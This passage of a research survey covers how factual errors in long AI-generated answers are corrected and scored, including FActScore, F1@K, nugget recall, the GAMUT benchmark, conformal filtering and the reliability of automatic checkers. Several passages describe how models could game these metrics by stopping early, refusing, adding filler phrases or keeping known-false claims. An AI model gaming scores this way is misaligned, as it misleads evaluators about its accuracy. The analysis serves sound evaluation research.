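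Counting the laureates for each year can reveal an incomplete correction but not the original swap. If the draft named all six people and swapped only Aspect and Agostini, it would still list three for each year. Moving only Aspect back to 2022 would leave four in 2022 and two in 2023, which contradicts claim (e).

The editor should also take each correct value from the reference instead of automatically swapping pairs. If both men were given the year 2023, swapping would change nothing. If three people each had the next person's year, swapping two of the years would leave at least one error.

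Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, but mostly in other settings. For step 1, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026), in *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, gave AI agents 60 office tasks, such as emailing "Alex" when several people had that name. Agents that acted immediately always chose the right tool but used it on the wrong person, document or record in 24 to 26 percent of runs. Making agents identify the target first, and ask when it was unclear, eliminated these errors, but the agents completed fewer tasks because they stopped to ask.

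Chiang and Lee's results support using step 2 to measure errors, though they didn't use it to correct any. The closest test of step 3 is in InstaBind-Lite, where listing each object with its color before answering helped some models but not others. Xu and colleagues' software did something like step 4 when it sorted wrong answers by source, and its sorting matched human judgment on all 200 answers they checked. But the software started with the correct table, which an editor would have to build from the references.

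The idea of correcting all the affected items in one edit is inferred from the example. A model acting as judge rated less than 2 percent of InFi-Checker's corrections as wrong in cases where InFi-Checker had found the right sentence and named the right type of error. However, when a sentence has several errors, InFi-Checker fixes the most obvious one first and leaves the others for later passes, so stopping after the first pass could leave a swap only partly corrected.

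## Measuring accuracy and completeness

An editor can make the Nobel draft accurate by deleting its two false claims, but it would then name no laureates. A useful test of a correction method therefore measures both *accuracy*, the share of an answer's claims that are true, and *completeness*, the share of the required facts that the answer includes.

### Counting supported claims

Most research on long answers has measured accuracy, often with *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023). A model's FActScore is the percentage of an answer's claims that a chosen reference supports, averaged over all its answers except refusals. The metric uses claims instead of sentences because 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims.

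Human annotators checked model-written biographies of 183 people against Wikipedia. InstructGPT scored 42.5 percent, ChatGPT 58.3 percent and Perplexity's search-based system 71.5 percent. An automatic version of the check came within two percentage points of the human scores.

FActScore rewards short answers. The formula doesn't penalize missing facts, so a biography consisting of a single correct sentence can score 100 percent. Accuracy also fell towards the end of the biographies, so a model could raise its score by stopping early. The score also excludes refusals. ChatGPT declined 14.2 percent of the requests and InstructGPT only 0.5 percent, and Min and colleagues presume that declining helped ChatGPT's score.

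### Adding a target length

Wei and colleagues (2024) proposed a measure that takes length into account. Their program, SAFE, splits an answer into claims and checks them with Google Search. If S claims are supported and N are not, the score is:

- precision P = S / (S + N)
- recall R = min(S / K, 1)
- F1@K = 2PR / (P + R), or 0 if S is 0

K is the number of supported claims a full answer should have. It replaces a list of required facts because, as *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, nobody can list everything an open-ended answer should contain.

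Such a list is possible for the Nobel example. Suppose a complete answer needs eight facts: the right year for each of the six laureates and the reason for each prize. The table scores the draft and four edited versions with K = 8.

| Version | Accuracy | Completeness | F1@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft | 3/5 | 2/8 | 0.46 |
| Wrong claims deleted | 3/3 | 2/8 | 0.55 |
| Aspect's 2022 prize stated twice | 5/5 | 3/8 | 0.77 |
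| Swap corrected | 5/5 | 4/8 | 0.77 |
| Missing laureates added | 9/9 | 8/8 | 1.00 |

For the draft, P is 3/5 and R is 3/8, which gives 2 × 0.6 × 0.375 / 0.975, or 0.46. Three claims count towards R, but only two are on the list of required facts. The third, that three people shared each prize, is true but not required.

F1@K counts claims without checking which facts are present. The faulty edit in the third row, which drops Agostini, scores as well as the proper correction unless the checker removes duplicates, which lowers its score to 0.67. An answer with eight true statements about Austria would score 1.00 without containing any of the required facts.

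The score also depends on the choice of K. *VeriScore* (2024) sets K to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models it compares on a subject. If that median were five, the corrected draft would score 1.00 even with four laureates missing. Adding a few models that give long answers could raise K and lower every other model's score. When the input contains all the required claims, *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) sets K to the number of those claims, so K doesn't have to be estimated.

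Checking claims one at a time is slow. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that VeriScore needs about 60 model calls and searches, and 100 seconds, to check a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to extract and check all the claims in one call, which made the process 6.6 times faster. The model's scores for individual answers correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80, but it gave a different verdict on 17.6 percent of the claims and missed another 15 percent.

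The recall formula printed in the paper counts all of an answer's claims, including the false ones. By that formula, the Nobel draft has a recall of 5/8 and scores 0.61. Deleting its two false claims lowers the score to 0.55. A model trained to maximize this score could learn to keep claims it had identified as false.

### Scoring against a list of required facts

Instead of using K, researchers can list the facts they expect in an answer. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), organized by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, introduced this approach in 2003. Assessors read the relevant documents and write down *nuggets*, facts they can judge as present or absent in an answer. They label a nugget *vital* if a good answer must contain it and *okay* if it is useful but not essential. They then mark which nuggets each answer contains, judging by meaning rather than exact wording.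 In the Nobel example, the eight required facts would be vital, and L'Huillier's 1987 discovery might be okay.

*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) automated both steps with language models. GPT-4o reads the relevant documents and keeps updating a list of up to 30 nuggets. A model then decides whether an answer fully supports, partly supports or doesn't support each one. On questions from TREC's 2024 competition for RAG systems, these automatic scores ranked the systems much as human scores did. Agreement on individual questions was weaker, so the method is better at comparing systems than at finding out why a system failed on a particular question.

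Nugget scores measure only completeness, so an answer that contained every nugget and ten false claims would still get full marks. TREC therefore also checks whether the document cited for each sentence supports it. This check measures faithfulness to the cited documents, not factuality. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition with 105 detailed, multi-sentence requests and a limit of 400 words per answer, which stops systems from raising their nugget scores by writing very long answers.

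Other methods take the required facts from a set of reference texts. In *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025) object that F1@K doesn't identify the missing facts, and they test three ways of finding them. The most elaborate compares the claims in the answer with those in the references pair by pair. With 20 claims in the answer and 100 in the references, it needs 13,900 comparisons. Simply giving a language model the question, references and answer and asking what was missing worked surprisingly well, but it was less robust and gave less detailed results. *Beyond Precision* (2026) also takes the required facts from retrieved documents and gives more weight to the important ones.

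These methods can penalize a system for rejecting a false reference. If a retrieved page dates Aspect's prize to 2023 and the answer rightly leaves that date out, the omission can count as a missing fact.

### Missing facts and wrong facts in 2026

*Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) introduces *GAMUT*, a benchmark from Meta that measures omissions and errors together. It contains 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. For example, a user might look at a dish and ask what it is and how to make it. Each question has a checklist of about 15 facts, sorted into essential, valuable and background.

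A plain list of required facts doesn't suit many such questions. If someone asks which dishes use an ingredient, no particular dish is necessary, so the checklist requires "at least two of the following" and gives extra credit for more. If the order of steps matters, one item checks the order, which could catch false sequences like those in MontageLie. Ninety-eight percent of the questions needed something beyond single facts.

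A judge model marks each item as met, partly met, missing or contradicted. The score for each level of importance is:

score = (met + 0.5 × partly met − 2 × contradicted) / (met + partly met + missing + 2 × contradicted)

The overall score weights essential facts at 0.6, valuable ones at 0.3 and background at 0.1. If all eight Nobel facts are essential, the original draft meets two items, contradicts two and misses four. Contradictions count double, so it scores (2 − 4) / (2 + 4 + 4), or −0.2. Deleting the false claims raises the score to 0.25, correcting the swap raises it to 0.5, and also adding the missing laureates raises it to 1. Unlike F1@8, this formula scores the faulty edit that repeats Aspect's prize lower than the proper correction, at 0.375 against 0.5.

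The table shows results for five of the 14 models tested. Scores are multiplied by 100, and the last column is for a version in which the question names the object instead of showing it.

| Model | Score | Items missing (%) | Items contradicted (%) | Score without images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.7 | 29.2 | 4.1 | 73.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1 | 38.6 | 2.6 | 59.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6 | 42.0 | 4.5 | 58.5 |
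| GPT-4o | 34.2 | 54.3 | 3.4 | 56.5 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 5.1 | 68.3 | 8.3 | 17.7 |

Even the best model omitted seven times as many items as it got wrong. Claude Opus 4.8 contradicted the fewest items but omitted more than Gemini did, which an accuracy score alone would not show.

Gemini 3.1 Pro came first, but it had also drafted the questions and checklists and served as the main judge. Human annotators revised the checklists. When Claude Opus 4.8 judged the answers instead, the ranking stayed the same and no score changed by more than two points, so Gemini's judging doesn't seem to have inflated its own score. But both judges used the same checklists, which may still favor the facts Gemini tends to select.

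### Deleting claims until the rest are reliable

*Conformal factuality* turns accuracy into a target. An operator chooses a level such as 95 percent, and the system deletes doubtful claims until at least 95 percent of its answers should contain no false claim at all. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, describe the steps:

1. Collect answers to a set of calibration questions and label each claim true or false.
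2. Score every claim, for example by how strongly the references support it.
3. For each question, find the lowest cutoff that removes all the false claims.
4. Sort these cutoffs from lowest to highest and choose the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of questions and α is the permitted error rate.
5. Apply that cutoff to new answers and rewrite the surviving claims as a text.

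The guarantee holds only if the calibration questions are like the ones the system will face later. An empty answer also counts as a success, since it contains nothing false.

In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) measured how much content this method removes when a system searches several times, using what it finds to choose the next search. Without filtering, 56–76 percent of answers were free of unsupported claims. At the 95 percent target, the figure rose to 96–97 percent, but mostly because so many answers were empty. The table shows what remained at that target.

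| Model and questions | Answers not empty (%) | Claims kept (%) | Non-empty answers fully supported (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, HotpotQA | 22.0 | 8.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Natural Questions | 31.9 | 14.9 | 92.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 51.4 | 28.2 | 93.8 |
| GPT-4o mini, HotpotQA | 10.8 | 5.2 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o mini, Natural Questions | 9.7 | 4.4 | 71.7 |
| GPT-4o mini, TriviaQA | 48.4 | 31.1 | 95.1 |

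For GPT-4o mini on Natural Questions, nine in ten answers were empty, and more than a quarter of the rest still contained an unsupported claim. Raising the target from 80 to 95 percent barely improved the non-empty answers, 70.3 percent of which were fully supported at the 80 percent target. The scoring method may explain this, because it measured how similar a claim was in meaning to the retrieved text, and a claim with the wrong year is still very similar to the sentence it misquotes.

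The systems probably lost some of this content because each run used only 30 calibration questions. For a 95 percent target, the formula in step 4 gives 31 × 0.95, which rounds up to 30. The system therefore had to use the strictest of the 30 cutoffs, and a single bad answer could make it delete nearly everything. With 1,000 calibration questions, it could have ignored the 49 strictest. At the less extreme 90 percent target, the systems kept 20 to 60 percent of the claims. The model that wrote each answer also judged which claims were supported, so the figures for Llama and GPT-4o mini aren't strictly comparable.

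Chen and colleagues tested how the filter performs when conditions change after calibration. When they calibrated it on claims written by GPT-4 and applied it to another model's claims, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, especially in mathematics. They also replaced 10, 25 or 50 percent of the true claims with plausible false ones, and the share of error-free answers dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration data brought the share back to the target, but far more answers came out empty.

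As a scorer, a small model trained to judge whether one text supports another did as well as large language models on biographies, with less than a hundredth of the computation. But no scorer can add a missing fact or correct a wrong one. Even a perfect filter could only delete the wrong claims from the Nobel draft, leaving two of the eight required facts.

### Errors in the automatic checkers

Most scores in this field come from automated checkers, which judge whether a reference supports a claim. Two checkers can be equally accurate but disagree about which claims are wrong. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five checkers on claims that people had already labeled. The best two, GPT-4 Turbo (76.2 percent) and the 7-billion-parameter Bespoke-MiniCheck (77.4 percent), had nearly the same average accuracy. Yet on 5 of 14 datasets, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims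 that at least one of them flagged.

They also made different kinds of mistakes. On one dataset of expert questions, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68 percent of the supported claims and caught 53 percent of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck's two rates were nearly swapped. At those rates, if 20 percent of a system's claims were unsupported, GPT-4 Turbo would flag 36 percent of all claims and Bespoke-MiniCheck about 51 percent. If a better method then halved the true error rate to 10 percent, GPT-4 Turbo would still flag 34 percent. Published scores can therefore differ by much less, or much more, than the true error rates do.

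When Godbole and Jia used the checkers to compare pairs of systems, GPT-4 Turbo got 26 percent of the comparisons wrong and Bespoke-MiniCheck got 20 percent wrong. In each mistake, the checker either found a difference where human labels showed none or missed a real one. Neither checker preferred the system that was clearly worse.

The checkers were weakest on false claims that shared most of their wording with the reference, as claims with swapped associations often do. In summaries and long answers, they caught only about half of these. The checkers also tended to reject true claims that were heavily paraphrased, which puts methods that rewrite their sources at a disadvantage against methods that copy them.

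Adding empty phrases can also raise scores. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) added phrases such as "the document discusses" to the end of summaries. With several specialized checkers, this raised scores by 0.1 to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1, about as much as correcting a real error did. In one extreme case, the score for a sentence about the PlayStation 4's release date rose from 0.33 to 0.76.

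These phrases hardly affected GPT-4o mini when it was asked to rate each summary directly, but its own knowledge sometimes interfered. When a reference contradicted well-known facts, the model rated a true but unsupported summary above a supported one in 3.1 percent of cases, compared with 0.2 percent when the reference was correct. A judge like this could slightly favor systems that ignore false references, even in a test of faithfulness to the reference.

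A good checker should also give lower scores to answers with more errors. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) tested this by corrupting 100 correct answers in four stages. In an answer about American independence, the date first changed from July 4 to August 5, then the year changed from 1776 to 1781, and by the last stage the answer had the colonies escaping Spanish rule. A perfect checker's scores would have a correlation of −1 with the level of corruption.

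Programs that split answers into claims and compared them with the correct answer reached −0.82 to −0.87, while language models that judged the whole answer reached only −0.62 to −0.74. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the best program used GPT-4o mini and the judges were open models, some of them small. But Llama 3.3 70B, which was used in both roles, reached −0.83 when it only split the answers for a separate checking model and −0.74 as a judge.

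These results are compatible with those of Ramprasad and Wallace, because claim-by-claim programs can track real errors well even if filler easily distorts their scores. Gharsallah and colleagues didn't test the effect of filler, and they gave the programs the correct answer to compare against, so the programs didn't have to find evidence. Checking claims separately also misses some errors, such as the blended biographies that D-FActScore was designed to catch.

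### When the answer key is wrong

FActScore assumes that its reference doesn't contradict itself, but Wikipedia sometimes does. In *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models*, Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues (2025) used an AI system to search English Wikipedia for contradictions to 700 facts picked from it at random. The system flagged 44 facts, and people confirmed 23 of them. The researchers estimate that 3.3 percent (±1.7 points) of facts in English Wikipedia contradict another fact there. This is a lower bound because the search may have missed some contradictions.

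In one case, a table listed 1492 as the year the French title Duke of Châtellerault was created. That was actually the year the first duke was born, and he received the title in 1515. A checker that found only the table would mark a model wrong for correctly answering 1515.

The 3.3 percent measures how often facts conflict, not how often they are wrong. When two facts conflict, one may well be true, and a false statement that nothing else contradicts isn't counted. The conflicts also affect tests built on Wikipedia. Among claims that the fact-checking dataset FEVEROUS labels as supported, 7.3 percent conflict with something elsewhere in the encyclopedia, as do 4.0 percent of the examples in the question set AmbigQA. Many methods in this field beat their rivals by only one to three points, so errors in the answer key could be as large as the improvement being measured. These errors are also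 most likely to lower the score of a system that correctly overrules its reference.

### What a fair test should report

A test of a fusion method should give separate results for correct references, false references and references that lack the answer. A single average depends on how many of each kind the researchers chose to include, as AdaCAD's uneven results on GRACE illustrate. The false references should include both absurd errors and plausible ones, such as a year that is off by one.

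The test should also count how many facts the method repaired and how many it damaged. Suppose two editors each start with a draft in which 80 of 100 claims are true and finish with 88 true claims. One repaired 8 claims and damaged none, while the other repaired 16 and damaged 8. Their final accuracy is the same, but the second would do more harm to a draft that had few errors to begin with.

To measure completeness, researchers need to list the required facts before they see any answers. Without this list, a system can score well by deleting whatever it can't confirm. The list should come from sources other than the references given to the system. Otherwise, a system that copies a false reference will appear more complete than one that rejects it.

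Evaluations should report right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, so that readers can apply their own penalty for mistakes instead of the one built into a right-minus-wrong score. For long answers, the equivalent is to report how many were empty and how accurate the others were.

The resources a method uses include model calls, searches and time per answer. Several of the methods that correct the most errors take many times as long as plain RAG to produce an answer. A fair comparison would give the simpler method the same resources, for instance by letting it search more or use a larger model.

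Finally, people should label a sample of each system's claims to measure the automatic checker's error rates on that material. Researchers can then use those rates to adjust the checker's cutoff or correct its estimates. Godbole and Jia found that both approaches can reduce the bias, and they advise repeating the labeling for every new subject area and system because a checker's error rates vary between datasets.
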